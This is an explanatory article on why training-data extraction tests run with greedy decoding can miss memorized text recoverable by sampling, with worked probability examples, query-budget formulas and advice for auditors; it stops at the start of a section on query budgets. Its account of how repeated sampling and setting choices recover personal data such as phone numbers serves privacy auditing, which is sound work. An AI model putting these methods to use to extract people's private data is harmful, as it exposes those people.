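# Why a training-data extraction test under one decoding method may not hold for others

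## What an extraction test measures and what a decoding method does

Training-data extraction means recovering a language model's training text from the model itself. Large language models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and can reproduce some of it word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed this for GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated a large amount of text with the model, picked out 1,800 samples to which it gave suspiciously high probability, and checked them with OpenAI. More than 600 were verbatim copies of training data. One contained a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and street address.

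Researchers and developers now routinely test whether a language model will reproduce its training data. The tester prompts the model with the start of a training text and checks whether it writes the rest. The result depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding method, which is the rule that turns the model's probabilities into words. Most testers choose the decoding method by convention.

### From probabilities to text

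A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first Llama models, from Meta, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one.

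After the model runs, a separate procedure called the decoding method picks a token and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the output is long enough.

Suppose the text so far is "The hearing has moved to" and only four tokens can follow. They are "Friday", "Monday", "Tuesday" and "June", with logits of 1.386, 1.099, 0.693 and 0. Raising *e* to those powers gives 4, 3, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

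Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Here it yields "Friday", and it yields "Friday" again however many times one repeats the query.

Most other methods draw the next token at random, after reshaping the probabilities in some way. Temperature is the commonest way of reshaping them. The method divides every logit by a number *T* before applying the softmax, so that a token *v* with logit *y*(*v*) has probability

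$$P(v) = \frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{y(u)/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the example's 4, 3, 2 and 1 become their squares, 16, 9, 4 and 1, and "Friday" rises to 0.53 while "June" drops to 0.03. At *T* = 2 they become their square roots, and the four tokens move closer together. As *T* approaches zero the method turns into greedy decoding, and as *T* grows without limit every token becomes equally likely. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, though, and at any setting above zero it leaves each of them some chance.

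Top-k and top-p sampling do rule tokens out. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *k* = 2, only "Friday" and "Monday" remain, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.8, the set also includes "Tuesday", because the original probabilities of "Friday" and "Monday" add up to only 0.7. The top-p set grows when the probabilities are spread out and shrinks when one token dominates, while the top-k set stays the same size.

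| Decoding method | Friday | Monday | Tuesday | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 |

The zeros matter to an auditor. If the training text continued with "June", no number of queries with this prompt would recover it under either of the last two settings, whereas plain sampling from the same model would produce the word about once in ten tries. A system can also combine these settings by applying a temperature, then cutting the list to the top *k*, then drawing. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues observe in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) that many production models use some form of random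 sampling. People who use a model through an API can often choose the method themselves.

Beam search is deterministic, like greedy decoding, but it compares sequences of tokens rather than single tokens. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible next token, and retains the ones with the highest total probability. Suppose the two most likely first tokens are "Friday", with a probability of 0.4, and "Monday", with 0.3, and that the most likely next token has a probability of 0.3 after "Friday" and 0.9 after "Monday". Greedy decoding chooses "Friday" and produces a two-token text with a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A beam search that keeps two partial texts also extends "Monday" and finds a text with a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Beam search can still miss the most probable text, because it may drop that text early if the first tokens have low probability.

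### The usual test

The standard test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A text from the training data is split into a prefix and a suffix, and the model is prompted with the prefix using greedy decoding. The text counts as extractable if the output matches the suffix token for token. In the paper's example, the training set contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

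Researchers call this discoverable extraction. The tester already has the text and checks whether the model will complete it. An attacker usually cannot do this, because an attacker rarely has the exact words that come before a secret. Testing this way therefore gives the attacker more knowledge than a real one usually has, but no similar advantage in the decoding method.

Extraction tests commonly use a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, according to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used in 2022, 50 tokens came to about 25 words. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), which describes a trainable memory component for language models, used shorter lengths. It gave each model the first eight tokens of an answer from the training data and required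 an exact match on the next sixteen under greedy decoding. The memory model succeeded on 49.7% of 1,024 prompts, and a conventionally trained model of similar size on 42.4%. These figures are not comparable with results on 50-token suffixes, because a capable model can often guess a short ending it never saw.

*PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, describes discoverable extraction as the most widely used measure of memorization in both industry and academia. Developers most often include the greedy version in the technical reports that accompany new models, because it needs only one query per text and gives the same answer when repeated on the same model. Computing time limits how much text can be tested. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that testing every sequence in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training collection, would take more than 30 years on a single graphics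 processor, so they used samples of roughly 50,000 sequences.

The test gives a yes or no for each text. It can give a "no" for a text that the model would reproduce half the time, one that it would never reproduce, or one that it reproduces perfectly except for a comma. The result also depends on the prompt. In the same 2022 experiments, on a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages, a model with six billion parameters completed 33% of the sequences when it had 50 tokens of context and 65% when it had 450. Carlini and colleagues concluded that some memorization shows only under favourable conditions. They meant long prompts, but their reasoning is not specific to prompts.

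### What the weights encode, what a procedure brings out, what a user sees

Discussions of extraction often conflate three things that can differ: what training stored in the model's weights, what a particular procedure can extract from them, and what an ordinary user will see.

Memorization is a property of a model's weights. A model has memorized a training text if it gives that text a higher probability than the text's general predictability explains. Showing this requires comparing the text with similar texts that were not in the training data. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorization for lawyers as being able to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. On either definition, memorization happens during training, before anyone prompts the model, and a copied passage in the output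 is evidence of it.

Extraction needs a procedure, which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, break down into a model, a decoding method, a rule for choosing prompts, a way of scoring the target text, and a rule for deciding when the score is high enough to count. Changing any one of these produces a different procedure with its own findings.

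A model can memorize much more text than someone could feasibly extract from it. The same researchers examined *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose training data included the book. They scored overlapping 50-token passages and compared the scores with those for passages from a book the same author published after the model's training data ended. By that comparison, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel. With 100,000 queries per passage, someone could expect to extract 12.3% of the novel verbatim with 95% probability. The rest of the memorized text had probabilities too low for sampling to reach within that budget. An auditor who reported either number as "how much the model memorized" without stating the procedure and query budget would mislead the reader.

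An ordinary user deals with a system that includes a model, a decoding method the company chose, and any safeguards the company added. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention systems that refuse certain prompts and others that check each output against a database of copyrighted works. Such measures can keep a passage from users while leaving it in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the term "regurgitation" for near-exact copies that appear regardless of the user's intent. This happens even without an attack. In the 2020 study, Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized training text among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do.

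Extracting training text from a model is evidence that the model memorized it, once the tester has ruled out lucky guessing. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that the model did not memorize the text, because another prompt or decoding method might still produce it. A failed test on the bare model also doesn't establish what users will see if the product samples with different settings.

### Privacy and copyright

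People can check many kinds of sensitive data, which matters for privacy because the model does not need to be right the first time. Someone who wants a phone number or a credit card number can collect twenty different answers and try each one. Hayes and colleagues criticize tests that allow a single attempt because a person who gets the number on the sixth query can do as much harm with it as one who gets it on the first.

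The data need not have been secret, either. The person whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them online for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still count this as a privacy violation, because the model can output the details in a setting unrelated to the project.

Members of the public now make complaints of this kind. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on reporting by Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review, described a software developer in Israel who started getting customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. It is plausible, as people usually assume, that such numbers come from training data, but this is unproven in any given case because chatbots can also search the web. An extraction test on the underlying model is one way to find out.

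From the start, copyright disputes over model outputs have turned on how those outputs were obtained. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed long passages of its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples out of many attempts. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a claim by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. It held that song lyrics count as reproduced both when a model has memorized them and when it delivers them to a user, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. According to *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, an account of the judgment by the law firm CMS, the court accepted that prompting a model can show whether it contains a work, and noted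 that very simple prompts had been enough. The same court reasoned similarly against the music generator Suno in 2026, which contradicts an English ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

When prompting a model produces the lyrics, that is strong evidence that the model contains them. A developer who argues that a work is not in the model because prompts failed to produce it has a much weaker case, and how weak depends largely on the decoding method.

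### One result, many decoding methods

To check whether greedy decoding was a fair choice, Carlini and colleagues compared it in 2022 with a beam search that kept 100 partial texts. Beam search extracted just under 2 percentage points more on average and 5.6 points more at most, and they concluded that the decoding method made no significant difference. They did not test random sampling, because it favours novel wording and they wanted to find as much copied text as possible. That reasoning is sensible for a single draw, but less so for someone who can draw a thousand times.

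In their beam-search paper, Cooper and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced a continuation close to the real one but not identical, which is a failure under the standard test. With top-k sampling at *k* = 40, the same model and prefix produce the exact text with a probability of 0.1431, or about once in seven queries.

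A result under one decoding method supports only loose inferences about another by calculation alone. If greedy decoding departs from the target at some token, the target's token was not the most probable one there. Its probability was therefore at most one half, so sampling at temperature 1 cannot produce the whole suffix more than half the time. A greedy success also doesn't mean that sampling is likely to succeed. If each of 50 tokens is the most probable one with a probability of 0.5, greedy decoding reproduces the sequence exactly, but sampling would produce it only about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

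So a result applies to a specific combination of model, prompt and decoding method. An auditor who has tested one decoding method but is responsible for a model that other people will run with different ones needs to know how much of the result carries over and what further tests are needed to cover the other methods.

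## How a test with one decoding method misses extractable text

A language model generates text one token at a time, but the standard extraction test requires all 50 tokens of the suffix to match, so the test fails if a single token is wrong.

### One wrong turn

Hayes and colleagues trace such a failure token by token. They gave Pythia 12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, the first 50 tokens of a training text. At each position of the 50-token suffix, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by probability. The training text's own token ranked first at each of the first 36 positions, so greedy decoding reproduced all of them. The 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token, and its output never returned to the training text.

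Given the correct 37th token, the model ranked each of the remaining 13 correct tokens first. Top-k sampling with *k* = 40 at temperature 1 can pick a second-ranked token, and with it the model produces the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six queries.

These figures also imply that the model gave the rest of the suffix a high probability. A second-ranked token cannot have a probability above one half, so for the whole suffix to reach 0.162, the other 49 tokens must have a joint probability of at least 0.324, an average of at least 97.7% per token. The standard test would report only that extraction failed, even though the model's predictions were nearly certain except at one point.

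Greedy decoding cannot correct such a mistake, because each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next one. Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, describe the same failure in GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older model trained on the Pile, where one wrong token often made the later ones wrong too. In the Pythia example, the training suffix had a higher total probability than the greedy output, because the slightly less likely 37th token was followed by tokens to which the model gave probabilities close to 1.

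Hayes and colleagues give four more examples of text that greedy decoding missed with the same model, all from Wikipedia articles. In an article on a village in northern Poland, greedy decoding placed the village south-west of a neighbouring one instead of east, then returned to the original wording. Top-k sampling gives the exact text 9.74% of the time. In an article on a sea snail, greedy decoding began a section called "Description" instead of "Distribution", and continued with the animal's size instead of its habitat. The exact text has a probability of 7.5%. In an article on Greece's team at the 1984 Paralympics, greedy decoding went wrong only in the list of categories at the end, and the exact text has a probability of 14.93%.

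The remaining case is the most worrying for privacy. Under greedy decoding, the model wrote that a Japanese handball player had competed at the 1984 Olympics instead of 1988, the year in the training text. If this were a private record, the date would be the sensitive part, and an auditor who saw the wrong date would pass the model. But someone who sampled from the model would get the exact passage about once in 11 queries. Accepting near matches would catch some of these failures, but here it would count an output with the wrong date as a successful extraction.

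### Settings that make a text impossible

Cooper and colleagues note in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that under greedy decoding, every text has an extraction probability of exactly 0 or 1. Other methods give values in between, except when top-k or top-p sampling rules out a token of the suffix, which makes the probability 0.

Suppose a suffix has ten tokens. At nine positions, the correct token has a probability of 0.95 and one other token has 0.05. At the remaining position, the correct token has 0.40 and two other tokens have 0.45 and 0.15. The extraction probability is the product of the ten correct tokens' probabilities after the decoding method adjusts them.

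Suppose a ten-token suffix has nine easy tokens, each with probability 0.95, and one difficult token with probability 0.40, whose strongest rival has probability 0.45. Sampling at temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, so it produces the suffix with probability 0.95<sup>9</sup> × 0.40, or about 0.25. Greedy decoding picks the rival, so it never produces the suffix. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales, which raises the easy tokens to 0.997, the difficult one to 0.416, and the whole suffix to 0.41. At much lower temperatures, the suffix's probability falls because the gap between the difficult token and its rival widens. At 0.1, the easy tokens are almost certain, but the difficult token, and therefore the suffix, has a probability of only 0.24.

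Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 removes the rival at 0.15, which raises the difficult token to 0.47. The other nine tokens keep their probabilities, so the extraction probability is 0.30. Top-p sampling with *p* = 0.4 keeps only the rival at 0.45 because it reaches the threshold alone, so the model can't generate the suffix. With *p* = 0.6, sampling keeps the two leading candidates at the difficult position and only the correct token at every other position. The extraction probability is then 0.47, the highest of all, so raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 takes this text from never appearing to appearing in almost half of queries.

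The setting *p* = 0.6 is not always the riskiest. The table shows the same calculation for two other suffixes, where the only difference is which of the three probabilities the correct token has at the difficult position.

| Decoding method | Correct token at 0.45 | Correct token at 0.40 | Correct token at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
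| Temperature 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00001 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |

When the correct token has a probability of 0.45, greedy decoding always produces the text, and sampling at temperature 1 is the least likely setting in the table to produce it. When the probability is 0.15, temperature 1 is the most likely to produce the text, and greedy decoding never does. No setting is the safest or the riskiest for all three kinds of text, and a real training set contains all of them.

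Hayes and colleagues explain that raising *k* lets the model sample from more tokens, which lowers the probability of those already eligible but gives previously excluded tokens a chance. When they varied the settings on Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, settings that allowed fewer tokens tended to extract more with few queries, while settings that allowed more tokens tended to extract more with many queries. Yu and colleagues, who counted one answer per prefix, got their best top-p result at about 0.6, and both higher and lower values did worse.

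The cut-off in a decoding method limits how probable an excluded text can be. Top-k sampling excludes a token only if at least *k* others rank above it, so the token's probability is at most 1/(*k* + 1). This limit is one half for greedy decoding, which is the same as *k* = 1, but only 1/41, or 2.4%, for *k* = 40. Top-p sampling excludes only tokens with a probability of at most 1 − *p*. A large *k* or *p* therefore excludes only texts that plain sampling at temperature 1 would rarely produce, but a small one can also exclude texts that it would produce often.

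Even wide settings exclude a great deal of text. Hayes and colleagues calculated the probability of 10,000 suffixes from the Enron emails under Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model of the same family. Top-k sampling with *k* = 40 made roughly 9,000 of them impossible, and top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9 slightly fewer. Sampling at temperature 1 made none impossible, although the probability of an email that the model has not memorized is usually far too small to matter. These zero probabilities come from the setting, so anyone who can change the setting can remove them.

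### Too few samples

A decoding method that can produce a text may still fail to do so during the test. Suppose a single query yields the target suffix with probability *p*. It misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the queries are independent, the probability that all *n* of them miss is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

and the probability of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find how many queries give a hit with a chance of at least *q*, set the miss probability to at most 1 − *q* and take logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 1 − *p* is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

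$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For the Pythia 12B passage, *p* is 0.162, so a hit takes about six queries on average. A tester who stops after six misses the passage 35% of the time, since 0.838<sup>6</sup> is 0.35. Reaching a 95% chance of finding it takes 17 queries.

| Extraction probability | Queries for a 50% chance of a hit | Queries for 95% | Queries for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.162 | 4 | 17 | 27 |
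| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a model has a small probability *p* of producing a text on each query, about 3/*p* queries give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In their beam-search paper, Cooper and colleagues give the example of *p* = 0.01, where detecting the text takes about 300 queries and estimating its probability accurately takes thousands.

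An auditor can use the same formula to interpret a run without hits. Suppose 1,000 queries all miss. The largest extraction probability compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 1,000 misses one time in 20. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.003. The auditor can rule out much higher probabilities, but can't conclude that the text is safe. If the probability is 0.003, the next person to make 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of extracting the text. An auditor who makes 1,000 queries for each of 10,000 texts with this probability should expect to miss about 500 of them.

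*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that, in the setting it studies, producing a training text even once in every 1,000 attempts with the same prompt is strong evidence of memorization.

The formula holds only if the queries are independent and the model, prompt and settings stay the same. If a service stores its answer and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated, the tester gets only one sample, however many queries they send. The same happens when a test script resets the random seed to the same value before each query.

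### Why testers still choose greedy decoding

With so many ways to miss, it may seem odd that greedy decoding became the standard. The main reason is cost. When Carlini and colleagues ran their tests in 2022, a model with six billion parameters completed about one 100-token text per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, testing 50,000 texts once takes 14 hours. Drawing 1,000 samples for each would take more than a year and a half. Hardware has improved since, but the second test still costs a thousand times as much as the first. (For exact matches, a tester can avoid most of this cost by calculating the extraction probability directly.)

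Greedy decoding is also attractive because its results are repeatable, as *PrivacyGuard* mentions, but in practice they can still vary. A graphics processor rounds the result of every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on which requests the processor handles together, and that the tiny differences can change the chosen token when two scores nearly tie. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on two types of processor, varying the number of processors and the batch size. In one example, two runs on the same question diverged because one gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other put "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the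 usual 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation.

This probably affects extraction tests less than it affects long answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a trial that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. Only one batch changed the output, starting at token 58, after a 50-token test would have ended. But none of these experiments measured extraction. The texts at risk are those where the top two tokens are almost equally likely somewhere in the suffix, and greedy decoding is also least informative on those texts. An auditor who wants a repeatable result should record the hardware, batch size and number format along with the score.

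The strongest argument for greedy decoding is that it comes close to the model's most probable text, and a memorized text should be among the most probable. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that greedy decoding does not guarantee the most probable sequence, so they compared it with beam search. The two methods produced the same output only 45% of the time. Yet beam search rarely succeeded where greedy decoding had failed, and its average gain was the 2 percentage points already mentioned. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they widened the beam search. Keeping two partial texts at each step gave 50.6% exact matches, and keeping seven gave 51.1%.

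In these results, searching harder for the single most probable text gains little, but much memorized text may remain to be found because the training text need not be the most probable one. In the *Great Gatsby* passage that Cooper and colleagues tested, the greedy continuation had a probability of 0.1477 and the real text 0.1431. Even a perfect search for the most probable continuation would return a near-copy there and fail the exact-match test. Beam search could have found the training text for the Pythia 12B passage, where that text was more probable than the greedy output.

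Carlini and colleagues left out random sampling because earlier work had found that it produced more new word combinations than other methods. The evidence supports this choice when the model generates only one answer per text. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on 1,000 passages that each occurred once in the training data. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduced 37.0% of the suffixes, and sampling at temperature 0.3, which stays much closer to the top-ranked tokens, reproduced 48.9%.

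### What repeated queries change

Hayes and colleagues reply that people can ask more than once, and each new sample is another chance to get the text. They therefore consider sampling the better way to identify extraction under realistic use, even though any one sample is less likely to match.

A success rate based on one query per text does not show how many more texts repeated queries would extract. If a test of 10,000 texts has a 1% success rate, the model might produce the same 100 texts every time and never produce the others, or it might produce each of the 10,000 with a probability of 0.01. With 300 queries per text, the test would extract 100 texts in the first case and about 9,500 in the second.

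Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. They calculated extraction probabilities for Llama and OPT, two model families from Meta, on five sets of 10,000 to 15,000 passages, and compared greedy decoding with several kinds of random sampling. With one query per passage, greedy decoding had the highest extraction rate, as Carlini and colleagues would expect. The sampling methods overtook it after 3 to 81 queries, all but one within about 20. For someone who can make 30 queries per passage, the one-query rate understated the leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

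The exact crossing points depend on how Tiwari and Suh counted. They treated a passage as leaked after *n* queries if its extraction probability was above 1/*n*. By the miss formula, a passage with a probability just above 1/20 has only about a 65% chance of appearing in 20 queries, so someone running the test could need a few more to find it. Two of the five sets also used suffixes of only four tokens, mostly names, which a model can sometimes guess. Neither point undermines the main finding, since sampling also overtook greedy decoding on the 50-token suffixes.

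The greedy rate can exceed what users will see when a service samples at random and allows each user only a few queries, because it includes texts that sampling seldom produces. Hayes and colleagues do not claim that greedy decoding always understates the risk. Carlini and colleagues were right about a single query, but their conclusion stops holding somewhere between the third query and the eighty-first, depending on the model, the texts and the sampling method, and most people who want a particular phone number would keep querying that long.

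## Choosing the decoding methods and the number of queries to test

An auditor can't run every decoding method with every number of queries, and a negative result covers only what the auditor ran. It helps to write down the claim before testing, for example: "Someone who has the 50 tokens before a customer's phone number, and who makes up to 1,000 queries to this version of the model at any setting its public interface allows, has less than a 5% chance of obtaining the number." The interface determines which decoding methods to test, and the query limit is 1,000. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restates a definition from Hayes and colleagues, under which a text is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* queries yield it with a probability of at least *p*. In these terms, the example claim is that no customer's number is (1000, 0.05)-discoverably extractable.

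Writing the claim before testing also prevents an auditor from choosing the settings after seeing the results. Extraction rates on the same model can differ several-fold between decoding methods, so an auditor who tries five methods and reports only the lowest rate can make the model look much safer than it is.

The claim should name the model version too. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses, and tested the model at intervals during training. Some addresses that they could not extract soon after the model trained on them became extractable later, when the model trained on other text that shared fragments with them. They found 177 such cases across 30 checkpoints and five training runs. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated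 the training step, only 10 of the 177 were still extractable. A pass for one version therefore doesn't guarantee that a later fine-tuned version would pass, even if the new training data contain none of the tested addresses.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | Decoding methods an auditor can test | What a negative result leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product with hidden settings | Only the product's own | Other settings, and the model without its filters |
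| Interface with adjustable settings | Those within the provider's limits | Text too improbable to appear within the budget, and the model without its filters |
| Interface that also returns token probabilities | The same, plus calculation for known texts | Texts nobody scored, and the model without its filters |
| Downloadable weights | Any | Other prompts and texts, and versions that people train further |

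In a chat product, the company chooses the decoding method and may not disclose it. An auditor can't change the method, but can ask the same question in many fresh conversations and count the answers. The product also places its own markers and instructions around the user's text, so the model replies to a prefix instead of continuing it. In *GEP*, Zhu and Tran (2025) built a small medical chatbot to study leaks, and they think such insertions pull the output away from the training text.

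Safety training and filters can also stop a product from outputting a passage that is still in the model's weights. A negative result applies to the product as it was on the day of the test, and the company may offer developers the same model with different settings.

Developer interfaces often let the caller set the temperature and top-p, and sometimes top-k. A temperature of zero normally means greedy decoding. The provider may restrict the range or fix the settings for some models, so the auditor should test the default and the extremes that the interface accepts. The test can't cover beam search if the interface doesn't offer it, and it will miss text that is too rare to appear within the planned number of queries.

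With token probabilities, an auditor can calculate how likely a rare text is under many decoding settings at once, instead of waiting for the text to appear. In their 2020 attack on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who could obtain the probability of any sequence but could not inspect the weights. Some interfaces return probabilities only for the few most likely next tokens. The auditor can then feed in the target text one token at a time and read each token's probability, unless that token is missing from the list. According to *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026), providers of closed models increasingly restrict access to these probabilities.

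Anyone who downloads a model's weights can ignore the developer's default settings and filters, use any decoding method as often as they like, and train the model further. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that releasing weights is irreversible, so a claim about extraction also has to hold for methods that people adopt later. An auditor of an open-weight model can't dismiss a text because the recommended top-k setting excludes it. Plain sampling at temperature 1 is a better reference, since it excludes nothing.

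A developer that offers only a chat product still has the weights, and should test them directly before testing whether the product's filters work. Google evaluated the safety of its Gemma 4 models without filters to see how the models themselves behave, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

### Where the evidence on settings conflicts

Studies disagree about how much the decoding method matters. Borkar and colleagues report the largest effect, with top-k sampling (*k* = 40) extracting up to 800 times as many email addresses from the training data as greedy decoding did on the same prompts. They prompted their fine-tuned models with 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text, generated 256 tokens from each, and counted the training addresses that appeared anywhere in the output.

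The 800-fold figure is the highest ratio in a series of models, and it compares the total number of emails extracted. It can't be a ratio of the distinct addresses in the main experiment, because top-k sampling extracted 283 of those from the model trained on the full set, and the ratio would be only 283 even if greedy decoding had found just one. The figure may count an address again each time it appears. Top-k sampling also produced more email addresses of every kind, including ones that were not in the training data. The experiment is good evidence that greedy decoding missed most of the addresses that sampling could find, but it doesn't show that sampling exposes 800 times as many people.

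Zhu and Tran found no consistent winner. They fine-tuned two versions of a chatbot with 347 million parameters, adding the names and symptoms of 1,000 invented patients to the training data. In one version, every record used the same sentence pattern. In the other, the wording varied. With prompts optimized for each version, they recovered these shares of the symptoms:

| Training records | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Top-k sampling |
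|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence pattern | 6.43% | 3.27% | 9.07% |
| Varied wording | 3.60% | 4.53% | 2.07% |

Top-k sampling went from best to worst in the version with varied wording. But that version's figures come from only 500 records, or about 18 successes for greedy decoding, 23 for beam search and 10 for top-k sampling. The five-record difference between greedy decoding and beam search could easily be chance. Zhu and Tran also chose the prompts differently for the two versions, so the wording may not explain the whole reversal. They cite an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues (2022) on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, in which greedy decoding recovered 7.60% of the targets, beam search 7.57% and top-k sampling 5.28%.

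*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) also finds no significant difference between greedy decoding and beam search when extracting email addresses from the training data of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Prompt length mattered more. Greedy decoding recovered 346 addresses with 50 tokens of context and 476 with 100.

Maricato studied only random sampling. He took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number, and gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before each one. He drew 32 samples per document at temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p cut-off. He then repeated the query with an unrelated prefix and did not count a document as leaked if its identifier appeared there too, to exclude addresses and numbers that the model produces in any context. He found leaks in 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%). The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5%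 for phone numbers, and it was about three times as high in code and similar files as in ordinary prose.

He then varied temperature and top-p and concluded that they had only a minor effect. For this test he used a different measure and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B. He recorded how much of a document's continuation appeared in the samples, and compared training documents with held-out ones. The gap stayed between 0.122 and 0.135 at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 and top-p values from 0.9 to 1.

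Maricato did not test greedy decoding, so his result is compatible with that of Borkar and colleagues. Switching from greedy decoding to any form of random sampling may change the results a great deal, while switching between random methods may change them little once each has 32 tries. This would explain at most part of the conflict, because greedy decoding beat top-k sampling in one of Zhu and Tran's versions and lost in the other. Repeated tries also cannot explain Borkar and colleagues' result, because they compared greedy decoding and top-k sampling on the same prompts without giving top-k sampling extra attempts at each one.

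The definition of success probably matters more. Borkar and colleagues counted any address from the training data, anywhere in a long output, as a success, which favours a method that produces varied text. Variety helps less on a first attempt when someone has the exact prefix and wants one particular continuation. This fits the single-query results of Tiwari and Suh, where greedy decoding did best.

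Maricato's flat result also covers less than it seems to. Almost all of the gap he measured came from code on GitHub, where it was 0.44. On Wikipedia, general web pages and scientific papers it was close to zero, so the experiment had little prose extraction for the settings to change. It is also an average. A change of temperature can make some documents easier to extract and others harder while the average stays put, and a person whose document became easier gets no protection from the average. (He also checked email addresses at two temperatures, on 200 documents, and saw the same pattern.)

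An auditor could reasonably test four settings: greedy decoding, the default that users will get, plain sampling at temperature 1, and a low temperature such as 0.3. The low temperature is included because some texts can be extracted in a practical number of queries only at that setting. Suppose that, at temperature 1, 49 tokens of a 50-token suffix each have a probability of 0.7, with one alternative at 0.3, and the remaining token has a probability of 0.45, with one alternative at 0.55. Greedy decoding never produces the suffix, because it chooses the alternative to that remaining token. Plain sampling produces it only about once in 86 million queries, because the product of the 49 probabilities of 0.7 is tiny. At temperature 0.3, each 0.7 rises to 0.944 and the 0.45 falls only to 0.34, so the suffix appears about once in 50 queries.

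Someone who can change the decoding settings can use all their queries on the one that works best. The test should therefore run the full number of queries under each setting that samples randomly, and count a text as extractable if it leaks under any of these settings.

### Setting the query budget

Someone may go after one record deliberately, and many users may also come across it by accident. The budget has to cover both.

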